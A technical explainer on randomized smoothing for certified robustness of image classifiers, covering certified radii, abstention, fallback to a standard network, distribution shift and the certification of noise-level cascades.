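# Certified classifiers that abstain, with a standard prediction as the fallback: accuracy on ordinary and shifted test data

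## How smoothed classifiers predict, certify and abstain

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier's answers provably stable. It runs an ordinary neural network on many copies of an input, each with fresh random noise, and returns the class that gets the most votes. If one class wins clearly enough, a theorem gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter the winner. If the vote is too close, the method abstains. When an answer is still needed, one obvious option is to return the prediction of an ordinary, unprotected network and mark it as uncertified. The combined system's accuracy, both on ordinary test images and on images unlike those in the training set, depends heavily on when and why the smoothed classifier abstains.

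The theorem guards against adversarial perturbations, which are changes made to an input on purpose to cause the classifier to err, usually too small for a person to notice. Many defences are empirical. In adversarial training, for instance, the developer attacks the network while training it and adds the successful attacks to the training data. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that surviving an attack shows only that this attack failed, and that stronger attacks later broke many such defences. A certificate is a proof that, for one input, no perturbation below a given size changes the answer, however the perturbation is found. Certificates are conservative, so the true safe distance may be larger than the proven one, and a missing certificate does not mean that an attack exists.

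"Size" here means Euclidean (ℓ2) distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.0 is enough to turn one value from black to white, or to shift 1,000 values by 8/255 each.

### The certified radius

Take an input x, a network f (the base classifier) and a noise level σ. Add to every pixel value of x an independent random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then run f on the result. Over the randomness of the noise, f returns each class with some probability. The smoothed classifier g returns the class with the highest probability, and Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, call that highest probability the smoothed confidence. Write it as p. If p is above one half, then g gives the same answer at every point closer to x than

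R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability to a z-value. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. At σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius R is therefore about 0.64. R is close to zero when p is just above 0.5, and it grows slowly but without limit as p approaches 1.

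The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Moving x by a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. All that is known about f is that it assigns a share p of the original cloud to the winning class, so the guarantee must hold for the worst f consistent with that share. Cohen and colleagues use an argument from hypothesis testing to show that the worst f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For that f, the winner's share after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation. This share stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Two earlier groups had proved guarantees with smaller radii for the same construction. The radius from Cohen and colleagues is tight, meaning that no larger one can be proved from p alone.

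The argument holds for any f, including a network of any size or architecture, a pipeline of several networks, or a random function.

A slightly more general fact, which Cohen and colleagues credit to two groups that published it after their own work first circulated, is important for systems with thresholds. For any class, when the input moves by a distance d, σΦ⁻¹(the probability that f returns that class under noise) changes by at most d. The same bound holds for the largest of the class probabilities, which is the smoothed confidence. The radius is a special case, since a class whose transformed probability starts at R above zero, the value for a one-half share, cannot fall below zero until the input has moved at least R. The bound also limits how much the confidence can fall before it reaches one half. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, an attacker who moves the input by 0.3 can lower the transformed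 value from 0.64 to no less than 0.34, which leaves a confidence of at least 0.75.

### PREDICT and CERTIFY

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling noise and counting votes, with an allowance for sampling error. Cohen and colleagues give two procedures. The first returns a prediction, and the second, which takes much more computation, returns a prediction with a radius. They set the error rate α to 0.001 for both.

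PREDICT works as follows:

1. Run the base classifier on n noisy copies of the input and count the votes for each class.
2. Take the two highest counts and ignore the rest.
3. Test whether a fair coin could plausibly have split those votes between the two classes (a two-sided binomial test).
4. If the test's p-value is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

The chance that PREDICT returns a class other than the true winner g(x) is at most α. It gives no radius.

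CERTIFY takes two separate rounds of noise:

1. Run the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies (100 in the paper) and note the leading class. This is only a guess at the winner.
2. Run it on a large number of fresh copies (100,000 in the paper) and count the votes for that one class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the class's true probability, such that the bound is too high with probability at most α. The paper uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact one for binomial counts.
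4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second round uses fresh copies because the class that won the first count probably had some luck, and a bound computed from the same votes would be biased in its favor.

Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 votes go to one class at σ = 0.5. The observed share is 0.9, but the lower bound at α = 0.001 is about 0.890. Since Φ⁻¹(0.890) is about 1.23, CERTIFY returns a radius of about 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 for a p known to be exactly 0.9. With only 100 votes, the lower bound is much further below the observed share. A fair coin gives 65 or more heads in 100 tosses with probability 0.0018 and 66 or more with probability 0.0009, so at least 66 votes are needed to put the lower bound above one half, and the radius at 66 is close to zero. With 10,000 votes, about 5,155 are enough.

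PREDICT and CERTIFY apply different tests, so an input can pass one and fail the other. Suppose the leading class gets 4,500 of 10,000 votes, the runner-up gets 1,000, and the rest are spread thinly over other classes. PREDICT compares 4,500 with 1,000 and returns the leading class, while CERTIFY compares 4,500 with half of 10,000 and abstains. In a narrow range of vote counts, CERTIFY can succeed when PREDICT abstains. If 100 votes split 66 to 34 between two classes, CERTIFY's one-sided bound is just above one half, but PREDICT's two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.0018, so PREDICT abstains. It would need 67 votes for the leading class to return a prediction.

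The 4,500-vote input does have a robust answer. The full theorem also uses the runner-up's probability, with R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) for a winner at p_A and a runner-up at p_B. Shares of 0.45 and 0.10 would give a radius of about 0.29 at σ = 0.5, before any allowance for sampling error. CERTIFY misses this radius because it treats every vote not cast for the winner as a vote for a single rival. Cohen and colleagues defend this shortcut by saying that, in their experience, the leftover votes mostly do go to one runner-up, but it still causes some abstentions.

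### Two reasons to abstain

An abstention can come from too few samples or from votes that really do split, and the remedies have nothing in common.

If an input's true smoothed confidence is 0.6, the top class gets about 60 votes from 100 samples, and it reaches the 66 required by CERTIFY in only about 13% of runs. With 10,000 samples it gets about 6,000 votes and passes practically every time, so drawing more samples fixes the abstention. If the true confidence is 0.45, more samples only make CERTIFY more likely to abstain. PREDICT, by contrast, can always separate the top two classes with enough samples, unless they are exactly tied.

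Cohen and colleagues measured how the number of samples affects abstention on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of photographs, at σ = 0.25. PREDICT abstained on 12% of inputs with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. (A sentence in their appendix gives 4% for the last figure, but the main text and the table both give 1%.) Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of correct answers from 65% to 69% and the share of wrong ones from 23% to 30%. Most of the additional answers were therefore wrong, so the smoothed classifier abstains disproportionately on inputs it would have got wrong. This is encouraging for anyone who plans to pass those inputs to a different network.

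At high noise, most of a smoothed classifier's errors come from split votes. Jeong and Shin sort these classifiers' errors by confidence. They call an error over-smoothing if the smoothed confidence is at or below a threshold p0, normally 0.5, and over-confidence if it is above. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, a smoothed classifier at σ = 1.0 failed on 43.8% of test images through over-smoothing and on 7.6% through over-confidence. An abstention rule with threshold p0 abstains on all the over-smoothing errors and none of the over-confidence errors.

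The threshold need not be one half. A designer who prefers fewer wrong answers can require a confidence of 0.7 or 0.9 before the smoothed classifier makes a prediction, but it will then abstain more often. The threshold also matters for attacks, because a perturbation smaller than the certified radius cannot change the winning class but can still make the vote close enough to force an abstention.

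### Why more noise buys radius and costs accuracy

For a given confidence, the radius is proportional to σ. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even when all n votes go to the same class, the lower bound on that class's probability is α^(1/n), which at α = 0.001 caps the radius at about 1.5σ with 100 samples, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000. At σ = 0.25, therefore, no input can have a certified radius of 1.0 with 100,000 samples.

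Noise destroys the detail that separates one class from another, so the votes scatter and the classifier's confidence falls. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate 110-layer network for each noise level on CIFAR-10 and ran CERTIFY over the whole test set. The table gives the percentage of images that the smoothed classifier labeled correctly with a certified radius above r.

| Noise level σ | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
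|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 22 | 14 |

Every zero in the table comes from the ceiling. In the first column, raising σ from 0.12 to 1.00 lowers accuracy on unattacked images by 36 percentage points. No row is best at every radius, so anyone who fixes a single σ has to decide in advance which radii matter. The pattern is the same on ImageNet, where accuracy is 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.50 and 44% at 1.00.

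Some of the loss is unavoidable, because enough noise erases the picture. Some also comes from the base classifier. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25 has a typical length of about 14, while the certified radius at that level stays below 1. A network trained only on clean photographs can't be expected to do well on such images. Cohen and colleagues therefore added noise to the training images, which requires training a separate network for every noise level, and each of these networks is of little use for anything else.

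### Denoised smoothing

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) puts a denoiser, a network meant to remove the noise, in front of an unchanged pretrained classifier. Each noisy copy of the input passes through the denoiser and then the classifier, and the two together serve as the base classifier f. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so the same certificate applies. The denoiser's task is much easier than defending against attacks, because it only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the method added and doesn't have to find or undo an attacker's changes.

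Salman and colleagues could certify correct answers at radius 0.5 on 4% of test images when they smoothed an off-the-shelf ImageNet classifier directly. Adding a denoiser in front of the same classifier raised this to 33%, or 31% when they had no access to the classifier's internals and trained the denoiser against stand-in classifiers. They also applied the method to commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. But 33% is well below the 52% they list for a classifier trained with noise, and the method still required a custom denoiser for each noise level.

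Diffusion models removed most of both drawbacks. A diffusion model is an image generator trained to recover clean images from noisy ones, at every level of noise from faint to total. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, noticed that denoised smoothing needs exactly this ability, and that the models were available for download. The only adjustment is to match the scale and noise level of the images the diffusion model was trained on. Those images have the form √a·x + √(1−a)·noise, with a different constant a for each step of the model's schedule. The method therefore finds the step at which (1−a)/a equals σ², multiplies the noisy image by √a and uses the model to estimate the clean original. At σ = 0.5, a is 0.8. An ordinary classifier labels the estimate, and that label counts as one vote.

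They compute the estimate only once. A diffusion model generates pictures through hundreds of small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each. When Carlini and colleagues ran the whole sequence, the outputs were sharper but less faithful, with invented details that sometimes belonged to another class. The single-step estimate is blurry but mostly right. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also describes multi-step denoising as slow and liable to accumulate error. Multi-step denoising is not always worse, however. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, Carlini and colleagues tried a sampler that adds no fresh noise along the way, and at σ = 1.0 it raised a standard network's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%. It needed 35 passes through the diffusion model for each noisy copy, which adds up to a lot of computation because CERTIFY uses thousands of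 copies.

With a large pretrained classifier, single-step denoising gave 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, where the best earlier method in their comparison had 57%. The advantage disappeared at large radii. At radius 3 the method certified 13.1%, and the best earlier figure was 23.4%. Their explanation is that under very heavy noise the diffusion model hallucinates, filling in an image of the wrong class. Later work has pushed the middle of the range further: Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, combined diffusion denoising with a second, local round of smoothing and report 53.0% on ImageNet at radius 1.5, against 36.0% for the best method they compared with. (Carlini and colleagues list an earlier method at 39.8% for that radius, so the margin depends somewhat on the choice of rival.)

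Denoised smoothing suits a system with a fallback because the smoothed classifier already contains a standard one. Running that standard classifier once on the clean image, with no noise and no denoiser, gives an ordinary, uncertified prediction. This requires no extra training and takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed for the vote. The standard classifier in the ImageNet experiments has an accuracy of 88.6% by itself, while the smoothed version reached 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0 on a sample of 1,000 images.

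A single diffusion model can also denoise inputs at every noise level, so trying several levels on the same input takes no additional models. It can also outperform a model trained for one level. Carlini and colleagues trained one model only on noise at σ = 0.5 and another on the full range, then tested both at σ = 0.5. A standard classifier scored 60.1% on the first model's outputs and 72.3% on the second's.

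The "for free" claim needs qualifying because the pretrained networks were trained on far more images than the rival methods. When Carlini and colleagues swapped their CIFAR-10 classifier for one with no outside training data, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 63.0% to 55.7%. Fine-tuning on denoised images raised it to 63.8%. Inference is also slow. Jeong and Shin needed about five minutes on their hardware to take a single vote over 10,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image.

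### Certified accuracy, average certified radius and distribution shift

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. Wrong answers count as errors however large their radius, and so do abstentions. At r = 0, certified accuracy is the smoothed classifier's accuracy with abstentions counted as errors. The published figures are approximate because each certificate can be wrong with probability up to α, but Cohen and colleagues found the effect negligible when α is small.

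The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean radius over the test set, with every wrong answer and every abstention counted as zero. Suppose a test set has four images: one classified correctly with radius 0.8, one correctly with radius 0.3, one wrongly with radius 1.2, and one on which the classifier abstains. Certified accuracy is 50% at r = 0 and 25% at r = 0.5, and the ACR is (0.8 + 0.3)/4 = 0.275. The ACR is also the area under the curve of certified accuracy against r, so a few very large radii can make up for many errors. In the CIFAR-10 results that Jeong and Shin report for diffusion denoised smoothing, the classifiers at σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.00 have nearly equal ACRs, 0.527 and 0.530, but their certified accuracies at r = 0 are 89.5% and 48.6%.

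Neither measure counts an abstention as a success, even when the fallback prediction is correct, so a system with a fallback needs an additional measure.

Everything above concerns test images drawn from the same source as the training images. Distribution shift is any difference between the two sources, such as photographs taken through fog or a dirty lens, drawings where the training set had photographs, or a new collection of the same kinds of object. A certificate against small changes does not guarantee correct predictions under distribution shift, because even a slight shift can exceed the certified radius. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 5% of the full range, which a viewer would barely notice, is a change of length 2.8. The largest radius in the CIFAR-10 table above is 1.5, and the smoothed classifier reached it on 14% of images at best. A certificate on a foggy photograph is valid,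 but it guarantees only that the prediction stays the same under small changes to that photograph, and the prediction may be wrong.

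## Returning the standard prediction after an abstention

When a smoothed classifier abstains, it returns no label, and Jeong and Shin leave the next step to the user. The user can count the abstention as an error, refuse to answer, pass the input to a person, return the class with the most votes anyway, or return the standard classifier's prediction. These options suit different purposes, and the choice can change what an experiment measures.

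### What to do with an abstained input

Scoring abstentions as errors is useful for comparing smoothed classifiers, because a classifier then gets no credit for images it cannot certify. However, the resulting accuracy is a poor measure of how many wrong labels a user would see. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, found that abstentions may lower a smoothed classifier's accuracy more than wrong answers do.

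Abstaining makes sense when giving no answer does less harm than giving a wrong one. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) studies recommenders, ad auctions and clinical queues that act only when confident and otherwise use a safe default, such as ranking items by popularity. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) lists three ways to decide how often to abstain: penalize both errors and abstentions, fix the share of inputs to answer and minimize errors, or fix the error rate and answer as many inputs as possible.

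Abstaining based on the noisy vote covers only some of the inputs that a cautious system might refuse. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity, where the model cannot reliably tell the classes apart, from novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. A divided vote is a sign of ambiguity, but the vote can miss novelty. When a picture shows an object from none of the training classes, nearly all the votes can still go to one class, and the smoothed classifier will then answer.

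Passing the input to a person suits high-stakes decisions that can wait. It also helps against attacks, since small perturbations rarely mislead people. The more often the classifier abstains, the more inputs a person must label. In the CIFAR-10 test at σ = 1.0 described above, over-smoothing errors alone affected 43.8% of the images, so a person would have had to label at least that many.

A related field, learning to defer, trains a rule for choosing who should decide each case. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes the field's usual objective as a loss with a separate penalty for each expert on each input. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a small example in which the model sees one feature, the person sees another, and neither feature alone determines the label. Even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers makes mistakes, because on some inputs both are wrong.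 The same limit applies when the second answer comes from a network instead of a person.

Returning the majority vote, even when the lead is narrow, requires no second network. It suits a service that must always answer and whose operators want every answer to come from the smoothed classifier. But the leading class in a divided vote may be a poor guess, and when the vote is nearly tied, fresh noise can change the label each time the system processes the same image.

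The standard prediction avoids both problems because the standard classifier sees the image without added noise and normally gives the same label each time. It suits a system that must label every input and mostly receives ordinary images. Jeong and Shin suggest it because it may be more accurate on inputs like those in the training set. However, the standard classifier has no protection against small, deliberate changes to the image.

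### How the choice changes an experiment

*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles abstentions in two ways. It uses smoothing to limit what a label reveals about the input. If every input within distance R of x receives the same label, an observer who sees only the label cannot tell which of those inputs produced it.

In one experiment, they smoothed a classifier that predicts from health and insurance records whether a patient is high-risk, and measured certified radii. Here they reported the abstentions. At σ = 1.0, the classifier abstained on 8.12% of inputs with 1,000 votes and 3.63% with 5,000. An abstained input has no radius at the required confidence, so hiding the abstentions would have made the guarantee look stronger than it was.

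In another experiment, an attacker tried to reconstruct a typical face for each of 100 people in a face classifier's training data. The attacker submitted synthetic images, altered them slightly, and used any changes in the label to improve them. This time, the protected classifier returned the majority vote for every query. With 100 votes at σ = 0.1, the attack's success rate fell from 73% to 4%. If the classifier had been allowed to abstain, the attack might have failed only because it received no answers, not because of smoothing.

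The distortion could have been large, because some of the tests used only 10 votes. A fair coin gives nine or more heads in ten tosses with probability 0.0107. This is above the paper's error rate of 0.01, so CERTIFY would have abstained unless all 10 votes agreed.

Returning the standard prediction would also have given the attacker a label from the unprotected network on each abstained query. The attack exploits how that network's labels respond to small changes in the input, so the result would have reflected both the protection smoothing provides and the information the fallback leaks.

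### Accuracy with fallback

Jeong and Shin score the combined system with a simple rule. A test input counts as correct in either of two cases:

- CERTIFY returns the true class.
- CERTIFY abstains, and the standard classifier returns the true class.

An input counts as correct if the certified classifier labels it correctly, or if that classifier abstains and the standard classifier labels it correctly. Every other input counts as an error. If the test set consists of foggy photographs, the standard classifier also receives the foggy photograph. Jeong and Shin call the share of correct inputs "empirical accuracy", but other authors use that term for accuracy under attack, so "accuracy with fallback" is clearer.

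They compute this score with 100 noisy copies of each image but use 10,000 for certified accuracy. Voting with only 100 copies sends more images to the standard classifier. Subtracting the published certified accuracy at r = 0 from the published accuracy with fallback therefore does not give the share of images that the fallback classified correctly after an abstention.

The score also differs from "combined quality," a measure common in research on abstention that Hendrickx and colleagues describe. Combined quality counts an abstention as a success if the model's own answer would have been wrong, while Jeong and Shin count it as a success only if the standard classifier is right. If both classifiers would have mislabeled an image, abstaining on it is a success under combined quality but an error under Jeong and Shin's score.

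### What the output should carry

A user who receives only a label cannot tell whether it has a guarantee. Jeong and Shin propose marking the fallback prediction as "uncertified". A complete output would include the label, whether it is certified, and the certified radius, which is zero for a fallback prediction. A program could then act on certified labels automatically and treat the others with more care. Certification does not guarantee that a label is correct, and fallback predictions are often correct.

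A radius of zero can mean something else in related systems. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that certifies the choice between two networks. When the test of that choice is inconclusive but both networks agree, the system returns their shared label with radius zero. With confidence of at least 1 − α, this is still the label the system would return if it could compute all the probabilities exactly. With a separate field for "certified" or "uncertified", users don't have to guess what a zero means.

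The threshold also affects which radius to report. If p0 is above one half, a change smaller than the ordinary radius can still force an abstention, and the fallback may then give a different label. Jeong and Shin derive the distance within which the confidence is sure to stay above the threshold:

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p0)).

At σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and p0 = 0.7, this formula gives about 0.38, while the ordinary formula gives 0.64. The two formulas give the same value at p0 = 0.5.

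### When the fallback system beats the standard classifier

When the smoothed classifier abstains, the system returns the standard classifier's prediction, so any difference in accuracy between the system and the standard classifier comes from inputs that the smoothed classifier answers.

Let a be the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier answers, c its accuracy on those inputs, and t the standard classifier's accuracy on the same inputs. Let s be the share of all test inputs on which the smoothed classifier abstains and the standard classifier is right. Then

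system accuracy = ac + s

standard accuracy = at + s

system accuracy − standard accuracy = a(c − t).

The system is therefore more accurate than the standard classifier only if the smoothed classifier is the more accurate of the two on inputs where it does not abstain. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two test sets of 1,000 images each.

| | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
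| Smoothed classifier answers | 800 | 700 |
| Smoothed classifier right on these | 744 | 651 |
| Standard classifier right on these | 784 | 602 |
| Standard classifier right on the abstained images | 160 of 200 | 180 of 300 |
| Standard accuracy | 94.4% | 78.2% |
| System accuracy | 90.4% | 83.1% |
| Difference | −4.0 points | +4.9 points |

On the clean images, c is 0.93 and t is 0.98, so the difference is 0.8 × (−0.05), a loss of 4 points. On the noisy images, c is still 0.93 but t is only 0.86, so the difference is 0.7 × 0.07, a gain of 4.9 points. The smoothed classifier is equally accurate on the images it answers in both sets, so the system gains on the noisy set because the standard classifier is less accurate there.

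The abstained images change the standard classifier's accuracy and the system's accuracy by the same amount, because the system returns the standard prediction on them. If the standard classifier got only 100 of the 200 abstained clean images right, its accuracy would be 88.4% and the system's would be 84.4%, still 4 points apart.

Smoothing can correct only the errors that the standard classifier makes on the answered inputs, so the gain cannot exceed a(1 − t). In the clean example, the standard classifier makes 16 such errors, so even a perfect smoothed classifier could add no more than 1.6 points. Real systems can probably gain little on ordinary images, because the images that the smoothed classifier still answers under heavy noise tend to be easy ones that the standard classifier also gets right.

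Whether the fallback improves accuracy therefore depends on what it is compared with. It adds s, which cannot be negative, to the accuracy measured when every abstention counts as an error. It improves on returning the majority vote if the standard classifier is more accurate than the vote on the abstained inputs. Only a comparison with the standard classifier shows whether smoothing has reduced accuracy.

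### Choosing which inputs to hand over

The same reasoning applies to a change in the abstention threshold. Raising p0 moves some inputs from the smoothed classifier to the standard one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it moves 100 of 1,000 images, and that the smoothed classifier is right on 80 of them and the standard classifier on 95. Accuracy with fallback rises by 1.5 percentage points, but the system loses 80 correct certified answers.

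Raising the threshold can make the smoothed classifier more accurate on the inputs it answers and still lower overall accuracy, if the standard classifier does even worse on the inputs handed to it. Doku proves that accuracy on the answered inputs never falls as the threshold rises if and only if the smoothed classifier is no more accurate in any band of confidence than it is above that band. This condition does not involve the standard classifier, so it cannot establish that handing over a band will improve accuracy.

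*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) gives the best rule for two models, which is to hand an input to the second model exactly when its probability of being right exceeds the first model's by more than a penalty for handing over. This penalty usually reflects extra computation. Falling back on a standard prediction takes little computation but gives up the certificate, so here the penalty can represent how much accuracy a designer would sacrifice to keep the certificate.

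An abstention threshold only approximates this rule because it uses the smoothed confidence alone, not the reliability of the standard classifier. If a clean photograph and a badly corrupted one both have a smoothed confidence of 0.55, the system treats them alike, even though the standard prediction may be reliable for the first and nearly worthless for the second. A threshold that works well on ordinary images may therefore work poorly after a distribution shift.

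### Always abstaining, and confident errors

If the smoothed classifier abstains on everything, then a is zero, and the system has the standard classifier's accuracy and no certificates. Accuracy with fallback could therefore be high even when the smoothed classifier is useless. Jeong and Shin came close to this case when they raised p0 from 0.50 to 0.95 in a system with several noise levels. Accuracy with fallback on CIFAR-10 rose from 84.8% to 97.8%, close to the standard classifier's 98.1%, while certified accuracy at radius 1.0 fell from 21.7% to 2.2%. A report of accuracy with fallback should always include certified accuracy, and preferably the abstention rate too.

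The fallback cannot correct a confident error, because the system uses the standard prediction only when the smoothed classifier abstains. In the clean example above, the smoothed classifier gives wrong answers on 56 images, so the system could not exceed 94.4% accuracy even if the standard classifier labeled every abstained image correctly. Similarly, the smoothed classifier at σ = 1.0 made confident errors on 7.6% of CIFAR-10 images, so adding a fallback with the same votes and threshold could give at most 92.4% accuracy.

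If the smoothed classifier abstained on all its errors, c would be 1 and the system could never be less accurate than the standard classifier. Jeong and Shin try to make it abstain on more of its errors by fine-tuning the denoiser. They compare the predictions for two noisy copies of the same image. When both copies receive the same wrong class, an added penalty pushes the two predictions apart, so that the votes on that image become divided. A confident error can then become an abstention, which the standard classifier may correct.

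## Trying several noise levels before falling back

A smoothed classifier at σ = 1.0 abstains on many ordinary images, and a system with only that noise level would send them all to the standard network. Some of these images could still be certified with less noise, because votes that are split at σ = 1.0 may produce a clear majority at σ = 0.5 or 0.25, though with a smaller radius. Jeong and Shin's system therefore tries several noise levels on each input, starting with the highest, and abstains only if none gives a confident answer. They call this sequence of smoothed classifiers a cascade.

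### The cascade step by step

1. Add noise at the highest level, usually σ = 1.0, and count the base classifier's votes.
2. If the smoothed confidence exceeds the threshold p0, return the leading class and stop.
3. Otherwise, move down one level, count the votes on fresh noisy copies and apply the same test.
4. If the lowest level, usually σ = 0.25, also fails the test, abstain. A system with a fallback then returns the standard prediction.

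Starting with heavy noise makes large certified radii possible, and stopping at the first confident answer saves computation. On the CIFAR-10 test set, a cascade with three levels took about 1.5 times as long per image as a single level. This fits the error figures given earlier. At σ = 1.0, 43.8% of the images had no confident majority and needed a second vote, and fewer needed a third.

At the default threshold of p0 = 0.5, the cascade is useful only when there are more than two classes. With two classes, one always has at least half the probability, so the cascade would stop at the highest noise level for every input except near-ties. With a higher threshold, more inputs would reach the lower levels.

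### The certified radius of a cascade

Suppose the cascade stops at level k and returns class ŷ. An attacker who moves the input slightly could change this output in two ways. The vote at level k could weaken until that level no longer answers ŷ. Alternatively, a higher level that abstained on the original input could gain enough votes for a rival class to answer before level k gets its turn. The radius must rule out both, so Jeong and Shin prove that the answer is safe up to the smaller of two distances:

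R = min{ σ_k Φ⁻¹(p), min σ_j Φ⁻¹(1 − q_j,y) }.

Here p is a lower bound on the probability of ŷ at level k, and q_j,y is an upper bound on the probability of class y at level j. The inner minimum covers every level j above k and every class y other than ŷ.

σ_kΦ⁻¹(p) is the ordinary certified radius of the level that answered. σ_jΦ⁻¹(1 − q_j,y) is the rival's margin, the least distance an attacker must move the input before class y can reach one half at level j. It follows from the bound given earlier on how quickly class probabilities can change, because σ_jΦ⁻¹(q_j,y) starts below zero and has to climb to zero before the rival can win. The inner minimum leaves out ŷ because the output stays the same if a higher level begins to answer ŷ.

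Suppose that at σ = 1.0 the leading class has probability 0.45 and a rival has 0.30. No class exceeds 0.5, so the cascade moves down to σ = 0.5, where the same leading class has probability 0.93 and the radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.93), or about 0.74. The rival's margin at σ = 1.0 is Φ⁻¹(0.70), or about 0.52. The certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.52.

Now suppose that the σ = 0.5 level gives 0.93 to the rival instead. The answer at that level is just as confident, but the certified radius shrinks to Φ⁻¹(0.55), or about 0.13, because a move of that size could raise the class with 0.45 at σ = 1.0 to one half. A cascade thus gives large radii only when its levels broadly agree or when the higher levels spread their probability among many classes.

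The formula above holds for p0 = 0.5. For a higher threshold, the proof in the appendix uses a more general version:

R = min{ σ_k(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p0)), min σ_j(Φ⁻¹(p0) − Φ⁻¹(q_j,y)) }.

The printed version takes a minimum with zero where it needs a maximum, so taken literally it would give a radius of zero to every answer below the highest level. Raising p0 makes it easier to make level k abstain, but harder for a rival class to win at a higher level. In the example where the levels agree, p0 = 0.6 gives distances of 0.61 and 0.78, so the radius rises from 0.52 to 0.61. At p0 = 0.7 the radius falls to 0.48, because it is now limited by the answering level.

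The cascade keeps returning the same class within the certified radius, so an attacker who stays inside that radius can't trigger the fallback by forcing an abstention.

### A simpler certificate that fails

Ignoring the higher levels and reporting the radius of the level that answered, 0.74 in the example, can give a false guarantee. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows this problem in cascades of classifiers that each return a label and a yes or no on whether the label is safe within a fixed distance ε. The cascade returns the first label that comes with a yes and reports that label's certificate as its own. If every classifier returns a no, the cascade returns the last one's label without a certificate.

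Their counterexample uses two classifiers. At an input x, classifier A has no certificate and classifier B certifies "cat", so the cascade certifies "cat". At an input x′ less than ε away, A certifies "dog", so the cascade returns "dog", because it checks A before B. Both classifiers' certificates are correct, because A also predicts "dog" at x, though without a certificate, and B still predicts "cat" at x′. The cascade's certificate at x is false because its prediction changes within ε of x.

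The same thing can happen with smoothed classifiers. In the example above, an attacker who moves the input by 0.6 could raise the rival's probability at σ = 1.0 from 0.30 to as much as 0.53. The cascade would then return the rival at that level and stop before reaching σ = 0.5, which would still favor the original class.

Mangal and colleagues turned the counterexample into an attack. It looks for a classifier in the sequence whose label differs from the cascade's, then searches for a nearby input where that classifier has a certificate and none of the earlier ones does. It can also target the last classifier, whose label the cascade returns even without a certificate. They tested the attack on cascades that another group had trained for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. In the worst cases, it succeeded on 88% of the inputs that a cascade had labeled correctly and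 certified, and it cut a cascade's accuracy to 11% when its certificates had implied 97%. Under attack, a cascade's accuracy was almost always lower than the certified accuracy of its single best member.

These cascades did not use randomized smoothing, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often an attack on a smoothed cascade would succeed. But a smoothed cascade has the same logical gap. Jeong and Shin can close it because the votes at each higher noise level show how close every other class is to becoming the prediction, which a yes-or-no certificate does not show. For classifiers that output only a label and a certificate, Mangal and colleagues instead propose a weighted vote among the classifiers, with a certificate they prove is sound.

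### From probabilities to vote counts

In practice, a cascade has to estimate all of these probabilities from votes. At the noise level where the cascade answers, Jeong and Shin use the CERTIFY procedure described earlier to get a lower bound on the probability of ŷ. At each higher level, they need upper bounds for every rival class at once, which they get from Goodman intervals, a standard method for bounding several class shares from one set of counts.

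Each extra noise level also adds another chance of error. To keep the total error rate at α, the recommended Bonferroni correction divides α equally among the levels tried. A cascade that stops at its second level uses α/2 at each level, and one that stops at its third uses α/3.

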